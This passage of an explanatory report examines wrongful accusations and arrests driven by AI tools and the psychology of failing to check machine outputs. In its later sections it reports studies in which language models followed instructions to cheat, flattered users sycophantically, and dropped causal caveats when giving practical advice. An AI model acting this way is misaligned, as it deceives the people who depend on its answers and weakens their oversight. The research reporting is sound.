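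The government decided in 2020 to compensate victims. Official answers published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total by the end of 2025 at more than €1.7 billion. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims. According to NL Times' summary of the story, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the government had accepted these parents as victims because the authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter. Records of the letters existed, but the politicians in charge would not let staff use them. The ministry replied that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, the government had again decided thousands of cases on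 an assumption it declined to check, this time in the parents' favour.

### Students accused by a detector

Universities now use statistical tools that estimate how much of an essay a language model wrote. Older plagiarism software points to the source that the student supposedly copied, so a lecturer can compare the two passages. An AI detector gives a percentage and highlights some text, but there is no original to compare the essay with.

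Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI, according to WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software*. Bergin (2025), reporting for the Australian broadcaster ABC, described the case of one of the accused students, Madeleine. She was on her final nursing placement and applying for jobs when the university emailed to accuse her of using AI. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" throughout the six-month investigation. According to NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI To Wrongly Accuse Students Of Cheating*, students had to prove their innocence against a case that relied on a single AI-generated report. The detector's maker, Turnitin, had warned that its reports should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

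Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, said that the published figures were "substantially overstated" and that the university had dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigation. Headlines about 6,000 wrongly accused students therefore exaggerate, since a quarter of 6,000 is 1,500, and the number would be lower still if Broadley is right about the total. But some of the other three-quarters may also have been innocent, because a student who had to prove innocence and had kept no drafts could have been found guilty anyway. The university has since dropped the tool.

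Other universities at least have better written rules. The University of Melbourne's deputy vice-chancellor for education told the student magazine Farrago that a Turnitin report alone "is not a sufficient basis for an allegation of misconduct". Staff may ask a student to explain the essay, a sensible check because it produces evidence independent of the detector. Farrago's interviews with students and tutors suggest that some staff still treat the flag as evidence. On its page *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, the university replies that critics wrongly assume a high score automatically leads to an allegation. That is a fair reply to critics of the software, but it depends on staff following the rules. On the same page, the university told students that they could not see the score or the highlighted text.

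### How many flagged students are innocent?

According to the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, if the detector marks 40 per cent of an essay as AI-generated, it is "98% confident that is the case". A lecturer could easily take this to mean that only 2 per cent of flagged students are innocent. But that share also depends on how many students cheat, so it can't be worked out from a figure about the detector alone.

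If 10,000 students each submit one essay and one in ten cheats, there are 1,000 cheats and 9,000 honest students. A detector that flags 85 per cent of cheats and 1 per cent of honest students, which is its false-positive rate, would flag 850 cheats and 90 honest students. (Turnitin has said that its false-positive rate for whole documents is below 1 per cent.) Just under 10 per cent of the 940 flagged students would have done nothing wrong.

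In general, if *c* is the share of students who cheat, *f* the false-positive rate and *s* the share of cheats whom the detector catches, then

innocent share of those flagged = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + *sc*]

The last column below repeats the calculation with a false-positive rate of 4 per cent, in case the detector does worse on a university's own students than in its maker's tests.

| Students who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Innocent share of those flagged | Innocent share at a 4% false-positive rate |
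|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 99 | 54% | 82% |
| 5% | 425 | 95 | 18% | 47% |
| 10% | 850 | 90 | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 4,250 | 50 | 1% | 4% |

The detector is the same in every row. The share of flagged students who are innocent falls from most of them, in a class where hardly anyone cheats, to almost none in a class where half cheat. The number of honest students flagged falls much less, from 99 to 50, so a university that finds 99 out of 100 flags correct may still be accusing dozens of innocent people.

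Nobody knows the true rate of cheating. Turnitin reported that 53.6 per cent of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI and that 10 per cent were more than 80 per cent AI-written, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026). Some of that use was presumably within the rules. If the figures come from Turnitin's detector, using them to work out how reliable the detector is would be circular.

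The risk of a false flag also accumulates over a degree. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an honest student who submits 24 essays has about a 21 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may trigger the detector repeatedly. A disciplinary panel might then mistake the repeated flags for confirmation that the student cheated.

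The same arithmetic applies to fraud detection. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reported Amnesty International's finding that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of one Danish welfare algorithm did not involve fraud. If fraud is rare, finding it in one case out of ten may still be much better than choosing files at random, and a short, polite inquiry does little harm to the other nine people. Suspending all ten people's benefits as soon as the algorithm selected them, which is roughly what the Dutch authority did, would harm those nine much more.

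### Arrests after a face match

Face-recognition software turns a photograph of a face into numbers and searches a database for the faces with the most similar numbers. It can return a convincing lookalike even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database, and larger databases are more likely to contain one. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists known American cases in which police arrested the wrong person after such a match.

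Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* dates her arrest to 14 July 2025. She spent almost four months of her custody in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

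MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) explains the mistake, which came out in March 2026. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo had run the photograph from a suspect's fake identity card through their software and got Lipps's name. Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance pictures of the suspect, which it had not. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the photograph on a fake card need not show the person carrying it. The software had compared the face on the card with a database, and the match may have been correct, but the detectives took it as the identity of the person at the bank. West Fargo's police said they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

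Zibolski sent the surveillance pictures to the state database only after learning of the mistake, eight months after the arrest. He temporarily barred his officers from using other departments' face recognition. He apologised for any damage to public trust, but did not apologise to Lipps because the investigation was still open.

In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger, a delivery driver, to a man the casino had banned. Police had plenty of evidence against the match but explained it away. Killinger's lawyers say he was carrying a pay stub, a vehicle registration and a union card in his own name. The arresting officer, Jager, reasoned that the two men were the same person with "two different IDs with two different names", as quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. Under that theory, Killinger's genuine documents were further evidence of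 a false identity.

According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a face match required corroboration and there was none. Judge Miranda Du ruled that Jager had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. But she let Killinger add the city as a defendant, so his lawyers can now investigate whether its police regularly made such arrests.

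An output can also seem corroborated when it is not. Jacksonville Beach police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024, accusing him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, the warrant relied on a possible face match and a restaurant employee who picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. The organisation is helping to represent Dillon, and no court has yet tested these claims.

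These two pieces of evidence are not independent, because the software had searched for somebody who looked like the man in the surveillance footage. If it finds an innocent lookalike, a witness who remembers the real suspect will tend to choose that lookalike from a set of photographs, partly repeating the software's error. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) argued in a brief in an earlier case that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive for this reason.

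Better evidence pointed away from Dillon. The suspect was a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. The ACLU of Florida says that police left these facts out of the warrant application. If so, the camera search was a useful check, but its result never reached the judge who could have refused the warrant.

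Judges may not hear about the software either. Randal Reid won a $200,000 settlement over his arrest for thefts in Louisiana. He was one of three people for whom a sheriff's office obtained and then withdrew warrants over one theft. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that none of the sworn statements mentioned face recognition and that they cited "a credible source" instead. A defence lawyer cannot challenge a search that nobody has disclosed. Because searches can go undisclosed, the list of known cases is probably incomplete, and it doesn't show how many wrongful arrests police make for every correct one.

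### An understated risk

All the people described so far had a reason to complain. But when an output makes a dangerous situation look safe, the person in danger may never know that the output exists.

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. Such reports help the court decide whether a child can safely live at home. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, staff had received information that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The worker's report described the doll as one of the "age-appropriate toys" the parents used to support the child's development.

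Every word of that phrase could be true of the doll, so a reader who checked only whether the child had age-appropriate toys would have found nothing wrong. The error becomes obvious only when the phrase is compared with the case notes. A legal officer who reviewed the report before a later hearing noticed signs that a language model had drafted it. The mistake did not change the court's or the child protection service's decisions about the child.

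The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. The signs included odd wording and sentence structure, which are unreliable clues because a skilful writer could edit them out and a newer model might not produce them. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, about 13 per cent, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. In September 2024 the regulator ordered the department to ban ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff and to block many of them until November 2026.

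This case suggests that collections of AI scandals are skewed toward errors that the victims can expose. People falsely accused of fraud have lawyers, press coverage and a strong motive to prove the mistake. A small child whose file makes home look safer than it is has none of these, and the error may come to light only if a colleague notices it or the child is harmed.

### Would people have done better?

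Officials also make mistakes and discriminate when they don't use software, so the fair comparison for an AI tool is what the institution would have done without it. A tool that wrongly accuses some people may still be an improvement if the officials it replaced wrongly accused more.

This is a serious objection, and some of the cases support it. Most years of the Dutch affair came before the risk model. In Dillon's case a human witness also picked the wrong man, and mistaken witnesses contributed to more than half of the American convictions that DNA tests have overturned. Lecturers are also poor at detecting AI-written work. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written exam answers under the names of invented students, and reported in 2024 that markers had failed to flag 94 per cent of them. But that experiment measured missed cheating, so it does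 little to show whether lecturers accuse fewer honest students than software does.

Michigan comes closest to a direct comparison among these cases. Findings in which staff took some part were wrong 44 per cent of the time, which is still high but about half the error rate of the fully automated ones. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, however, so staff may have handled the clearer ones, and their work still started from the program's output. None of these institutions seems to have run the obvious trial, which is to put some files through the old procedure and some through the new, then have people who don't know which is which check the results.

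The best evidence for the objection comes from systems that researchers measured carefully. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide which defendants wait for trial in jail. In 2018 they estimated that an algorithm could have reduced the number jailed by up to about 40 per cent without any rise in the missed court dates and crimes that detention is supposed to prevent. This was a simulation, and judges may have known things about defendants that the data left out, but it still gives good reason to doubt that unaided judgement is always safer.

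But the study only supports using tools that someone has measured against the alternative, so an institution that has measured neither its tool nor its staff can't rely on it. The number of people harmed also depends on how many decisions are made, which an error rate doesn't show. Before Robodebt, Australian officials investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. If they had been wrong in 30 per cent of cases (an invented figure), they would have harmed 6,000 people a year. An automated scheme that was wrong only 10 per cent of the time but pursued 400,000 people would harm 40,000, all of whom would need staff to answer their calls.

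## Why people inside organisations do not check

Opening the right file, payslip or case note would have revealed most of the errors described so far. There are at least four explanations for why nobody looked, but writers tend not to distinguish between them, and people often settle on just one, "automation bias".

In the college example, the clerk might have believed the sentence about the second house because a computer produced it, which would be automation bias. Or the clerk might already have suspected the student of exaggerating and accepted the sentence because it fitted that suspicion, which researchers call *selective adherence*. The college might have allowed two minutes per file, in which case the cause was organisational pressure. The clerk might also have found it easier to refuse a grant when the chatbot supplied the refusal, because delegating a task can make a person feel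 somewhat less responsible for the result.

All four reasons can apply to one decision, but they need different remedies. A course on the failings of chatbots won't help a clerk who has two minutes per file. The reasons also apply to different people. The bursar thought the memo was the clerk's own work, so automation bias can't explain why the bursar signed it.

### Trusting the machine too much

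The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a social worker who opens only the files that a program marks as urgent will make an error of omission whenever the program misses a child in danger. Researchers know much more about errors of commission, because they can plant a wrong answer and count the people who accept it. Organisations probably know more about them too, because people don't complain about warnings that never appeared.

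Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimate in view. The program improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates between 6 and 11 per cent.

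Some of that 7 per cent may be ordinary inconsistency, because people seldom make exactly the same estimate twice and the pathologists didn't repeat their estimates without the program. The figure also doesn't apply directly to office work, because the pathologists had already judged each image once, while a clerk who starts from a chatbot's paragraph has no earlier judgement to abandon.

In a much larger experiment, checking was the participants' only task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes. They scored answers for the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

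The workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. This is a poor result for people who had the evidence on the same screen, since someone who rejected every figure without reading it would have scored 57 per cent. Their performance depended mostly on the kind of mistake. They caught 82 per cent of garbled numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31 per cent of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

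In many of the failures, therefore, the workers did check. They looked at independent evidence, as the evidence test requires, but didn't know enough to see what was wrong with the figure. An organisation that puts an untrained person in charge of checking can expect the same failures.

Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment for the finding that people corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they let more wrong figures through than the others did. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent against 66), though this difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The extra step made people more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong. It would still do more harm than good in an office where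 accepting a wrong figure leads to a wrongful accusation and rejecting a correct one leads to a less damaging delay.

About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who thought well of it missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence and the workers may already have been trying. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Bengio and colleagues report other research in which people's early experience of a system strongly shaped how they used it later, so the evidence on this conflicts.

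### Distrusting good advice

People sometimes trust machines too much, but they also reject advice from machines that are more accurate than they are, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it beat the human alternative. Simply making people more suspicious of machines would therefore not solve the problem.

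Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

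In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 45.1 and 44.4 per cent of rounds respectively.

That last pair of figures is almost certainly too high. The analysis covers 516 of the cadets' rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 people would have had. If it included only rounds where the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, it should cover about half as many, because the advice was random. The analysis therefore seems to count a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and changed nothing as having rejected correct advice.

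A rough correction assumes that the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in their practice rounds. On that assumption, they stuck to a wrong answer in about half of the rounds where correct advice contradicted them, and gave up a right answer in about a tenth of the rounds where wrong advice contradicted them. Rejecting good advice was therefore probably the more common mistake, but by a smaller margin than the published figures suggest. Kahn and colleagues add that someone who doesn't switch may trust their own eyes without particularly distrusting the AI.

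The cadets' better results may owe something to their training, which includes work with AI, but the comparison can't establish that, partly because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The public also got only 52 per cent of their two-way practice rounds right, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Sensibly, they were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when testing was unfinished, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

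*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of aversion. In six experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters, however, discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result. The pathologists also relied less on the program the longer they had practised. Experience seems to make people rely less on a machine in general, so they are less likely to adopt its errors but also benefit less from its good advice.

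These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the experiments measure how far people move towards advice, and only some measure whether they move at the right times. An official who rejects a sound fraud warning without opening the file has failed to check it, and so has one who acts on a false warning without opening the file. Training that only raises or lowers trust would replace one of these errors with the other.

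### Accepting the output when it suits

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who introduced the term selective adherence, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether officials defer to algorithms in general or use them selectively. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

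The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

Only the third experiment used civil servants, 1,345 of them, and selective adherence did not appear among them. The best-known evidence for it therefore comes from members of the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment on civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair had become a national scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the officials may instead have known which answer would look good, or the effect may be weaker among people who make such decisions for a living.

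Selective adherence still fits some real cases, such as the West Midlands Police briefing, better than automation bias does. It is also harder to detect from outside. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 fraud warnings and its staff overrule 20, all concerning applicants with Dutch surnames. The staff have checked only the warnings that surprised them, but a manager who sees only the overall rate of disagreement might conclude that they are thinking for themselves.

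The comparison with human experts also casts some doubt on automation bias as an explanation for carelessness in general. The West Point cadets switched their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds after advice from an AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pathology experiment had no human adviser, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have deferred as much to a respected colleague. Much of what people call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. If so, a chatbot adds to the problem mainly because it can supply so much advice so easily.

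### When the work leaves no time to check

The bursar had forty memos to sign in an afternoon. If it takes fifteen minutes to compare a memo with the application behind it, checking all forty would take ten hours. In a four-hour afternoon, even a bursar with no biases could check only sixteen and would have to sign or postpone the rest.

Experiments confirm that haste changes how people use advice. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists assess images with the help of a program and set a time limit for half of them. Under the time limit, the pathologists relied more heavily on the program and made larger errors, though they did not switch to wrong advice more often. An auditor who counted only mistakes would have missed the harm.

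A reliable tool adds to the pressure not to check. If a chatbot is right about 95 applicants in 100, a clerk who opens 20 files will on average find one mistake, and a manager who counts completed files will think the clerk wasted most of a day. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

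A more accurate tool can do less harm overall even when staff check its output less carefully. Suppose an old tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and staff catch half of the errors, so errors get through in 5 per cent of cases. A new tool is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, but staff have relaxed and catch only a tenth of the errors, so 3.6 per cent get through. Fewer people are harmed, but when the new tool gets someone's case wrong, staff are much less likely to catch the mistake. An organisation that still advertises its human checks is then promising something it no longer provides.

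Of the organisational pressures, fear of overruling the system has the least experimental support. An official who wrongly overrules a fraud warning has made a personal mistake, whereas one who follows a wrong warning can say that anybody would have done the same. Most of these experiments can't measure how strong this motive is, because the participants had no boss, target or career to protect. In the humanities grants case, the acting chairman objected to some of the rationales and the DOGE officials overrode him, which would probably discourage others from objecting.

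The tool may give busy people less reason to check its output. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four current language models descriptions of correlations involving organisations' adoption of generative AI, where the data could not establish causation. When the prompt asked for an academic assessment, the models pointed this out in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. When it asked for practical advice, the rate fell to between 7 and 18 per cent. Among prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, one response in 200 included the warning.

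Managers mostly ask practical questions. A manager who asks for three reasons to extend a scheme will therefore tend to get three confident reasons, although the same model would have listed the flaws for a student. Okumura also found that a one-line request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the warning back in 71 to 100 per cent of cases. An office could easily make this request a habit, although it would not replace independent evidence. The experiment tested only models, so we don't know how many managers would have heeded the warning.

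### Getting a result without asking for it

The remaining, less innocent explanation is that people sometimes prefer not to know how a machine reached a convenient result. The best evidence is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 experiments published in *Nature*.

In the basic version, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but the researchers can see how reports change when people hand the reporting over to a machine. They gave participants different ways of instructing it:

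| How the participant reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers personally | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The pattern was almost the same whether people had to delegate or chose to. Köbis and colleagues explain it by saying that people find it morally harder to cheat when they have to give an explicit order. Someone who writes "if the die shows a one, report a six" can see that this is an instruction to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. The categories aren't perfectly equivalent, since nudging the dial is a vaguer act than making a false report, but the result held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead. The psychological explanation is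 less secure, because they asked participants about their moral emotions in each study and found no clear pattern.

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as one does with a chatbot, they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. In a second task, where participants declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare 83 per cent of the income and humans 85 per cent. But language models carried out roughly 60 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task, while human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent, although they lost money by refusing. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

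None of this measures failure to check, and the participants cheated for their own gain, whereas few clerks gain anything by refusing a grant. But it suggests two ways delegation could weaken checking in an office. First, a vague request lets a person benefit from an answer without stating what they wanted. In the humanities grants case, Fox never had to write that a Dutch colonial house should lose its funding because of its link to diversity, and reading the application would only have made ChatGPT's reply harder to use. Second, an organisation that replaces junior staff with software loses people who might have refused an instruction. If a manager tells ten clerks to find a reason to reject every applicant, at least one may complain.

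### What a laboratory can show about an office

Experiments like these can show that a tendency exists and what makes it stronger, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens in a tax office. The online workers who judged emissions tables had no knowledge of the subject, and no applicant would suffer from their mistakes, so they may have been more careless than officials would be. On the other hand, more than half of the figures they scored were wrong, an error rate that would soon put users of a working system on their guard. People who see an error once a month may well be less vigilant than these workers were.

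Experiments in which people read a description and say what they would do have a further weakness, because participants can give the conscientious answer without having to do the work. They also last minutes, while officials use the same tool for years. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with it. If caseworkers lose skill in the same way, an organisation that began with capable checkers could end up with staff who can no longer recognise a wrong answer.

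In a rough comparison from real work, 44 per cent of fraud findings at Michigan's benefits agency were wrong even when staff had taken part. That is far worse than anything in the pathology study, but the figure reflects faults in the program and the rules as well as every cause discussed here, and nobody can now separate their effects. A convincing field study would plant known errors among real files, with safeguards for the applicants, and record which ones staff caught under different workloads. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, "reliance drills", which organisations could use to test whether staff depend too heavily on AI.

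### Who answers for a predictable failure

The research strengthens the case that managers are responsible when they give staff too little training and time to check, though it doesn't refute the everyday argument. A manager who gives an untrained clerk two minutes per file can foresee that errors will get through, just as a haulage firm can foresee accidents if its timetable leaves drivers no time to sleep. The manager therefore meets Porter and colleagues' conditions for responsibility.

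Kahn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about armies. They write that if soldiers trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because standing procedures instruct them to, the cause lies in decisions made high up in the organisation, not in operator bias.

One objection is that people are often to blame for wrongdoing even when its overall rate is predictable. Traffic police can forecast roughly how many people will speed next weekend, and every one of those drivers is still to blame. Most of the pathologists' assessments did not go wrong in this way, so people can evidently resist wrong advice.

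The objection is right that predictability alone excuses nobody. Operators are less to blame when their working conditions made it hard to do better, and how hard it was depends on why they didn't check. The bursar who can check only sixteen memos out of forty has a strong excuse for missing an error in one of the others, at least if somebody else set the number. A clerk whom the college told to treat the chatbot as reliable has a fair excuse. An official who checks only the answers that go against their prejudices has very little excuse, and one who avoided looking because the answer was useful has none. Managers may also be at fault in all these cases, since they could have trained people, sampled the files or allowed more time. This doesn't always reduce the operator's blame, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same refusal.

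Even an overworked employee can usually do something short of a full check. A clerk with two minutes per file may be unable to find out whether a student's parents own a second house, but could still write at the top of the memo to the bursar that a chatbot wrote part of it and that nobody has compared that part with the student's application. The bursar would then know which memos to check first.

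## Whether an AI has goals or a conscience beyond its user's

If the clerk's note tells the bursar that a chatbot wrote part of a memo, the bursar may still wonder whose judgement that part contains. According to the first premise of the everyday argument, it can only be the clerk's, because an AI has no goals or conscience beyond its user's. The premise combines at least four claims:

1. The AI has no aims at all.
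2. It has no aims except its user's.
3. It has no moral understanding.
4. Nobody can punish it or make it answer for what it does.

Some of these four claims can be true while others are false. A dog has aims of its own but little or no moral understanding. Ambassadors have both, but the host country's courts usually can't punish them. People who call a chatbot "just a tool" could mean any of the four, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

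### The case for the premise

As Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy*, a model stays idle until a person puts it to work, for example by typing a prompt or setting it a goal. ChatGPT did not decide on its own to look for humanities grants to cancel.

An AI starts work only when a user instructs it, but this doesn't tell us whose aims shape the rest of the work. A benefits officer also does nothing about a claim until it arrives, and we don't conclude that the officer's judgement belongs to the claimant. An AI agent may also work for hours on one instruction, choosing steps that its user never thought of.

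A second argument comes from how language models produce text. In *The Illusion of Friendship*, Islam (2026) discusses people who become attached to chatbots and in some cases propose marriage to them. Islam argues that, because a chatbot works by predicting text, a message such as "I'm here to listen" doesn't come from anybody's wish to listen. On this view, chatbots lack consciousness, intention and accountability.

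Pointing out that a chatbot only does arithmetic may help someone who has fallen in love with it, but it doesn't settle whether the system has aims. A chess program also only does arithmetic, yet the easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it is trying to win. A cell-by-cell description of a person's brain wouldn't include any wishes either.

The best evidence for the premise is how readily models go along with their users. In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models carried out many instructions to cheat that human assistants refused, roughly as one would expect if the models had no conscience beyond their users'. Models also tend to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call *sycophancy*. One cause is that makers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate answers higher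 when they agree with them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and human respondents reacted to people's accounts of their own behaviour. The models endorsed the behaviour about 50 per cent more often than the humans did, even when the person described deceiving or manipulating someone. In another experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who had a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants also rated sycophantic answers as better, so a company that trains on ratings has a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

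A sycophantic model can work against its user's aims. An official who asks whether a claimant has lied presumably wants the correct answer, but a sycophantic model is likely to give the answer the official seems to expect. If that answer is wrong, the model has defeated the official's aim by following the official's hints. The official didn't ask for flattery; the model's training produced it. If ChatGPT did supply Fox with reasons in order to please him, as McMahon suspected, this was at least partly because of choices other people had made before Fox typed anything.

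Sycophancy also makes a chatbot less useful for checking a suspicion. If an official says in the prompt that they suspect a claimant and the chatbot agrees, it may only be repeating the suspicion, so the official can't treat its answer as a second opinion.

### Values that the user did not choose

AI companies write down some of the values they want their models to have. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long document that it calls a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it in training to produce example material and rank responses. Most of the constitution consists of principles for the model to weigh, but it also sets fixed limits, such as a ban on helping anyone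 make biological weapons. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, first published in 2024, also sets limits that users can't remove.

These documents make the user one party among several. Anthropic distinguishes three "principals" whose wishes Claude should consider: the company itself, the businesses that build products on its models, and the end users. (It calls the businesses "operators", but they are closer to what this report calls deployers.) The legal website Lawfare notes that the constitution's values take precedence over any other instructions, from Anthropic or a user. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should be open about declining a task, like a "transparent conscientious objector". If the training works, Claude will refuse when a clerk asks for something the document rules out, on grounds the clerk had no part in choosing.

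A company's staff can ignore its published code of conduct, and its models could also behave differently from how it intended. The maker's intentions are therefore only a rough guide to what a model does in a particular office.

### The same question, different answers

If models added nothing to their users' aims, they should give similar answers to the same request. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) tested five models on a small decision of the kind that institutions make. Each model played a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV with only one of two people. The two held the same academic rank, but one came from a country in the "Global North" (mostly rich countries) and the other from a country in the "Global South" (mostly poorer ones). The researchers paired each of 32 northern countries with each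 of 80 southern ones, in both orders, for a total of 307,200 prompts.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the person from the Global South. Each figure is the median across the twelve combinations of resource and academic rank.

| Model | Southern requester listed second | Southern requester listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 92% |
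| GPT-4o | 68% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 52% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2% | 20% |

The three large commercial models usually chose the southern requester, and the two small models usually chose the northern one. The prompt asked for neither preference. An office that replaced Gemini with Gemma, from the same company, could therefore switch which requesters it favours without anyone deciding to.

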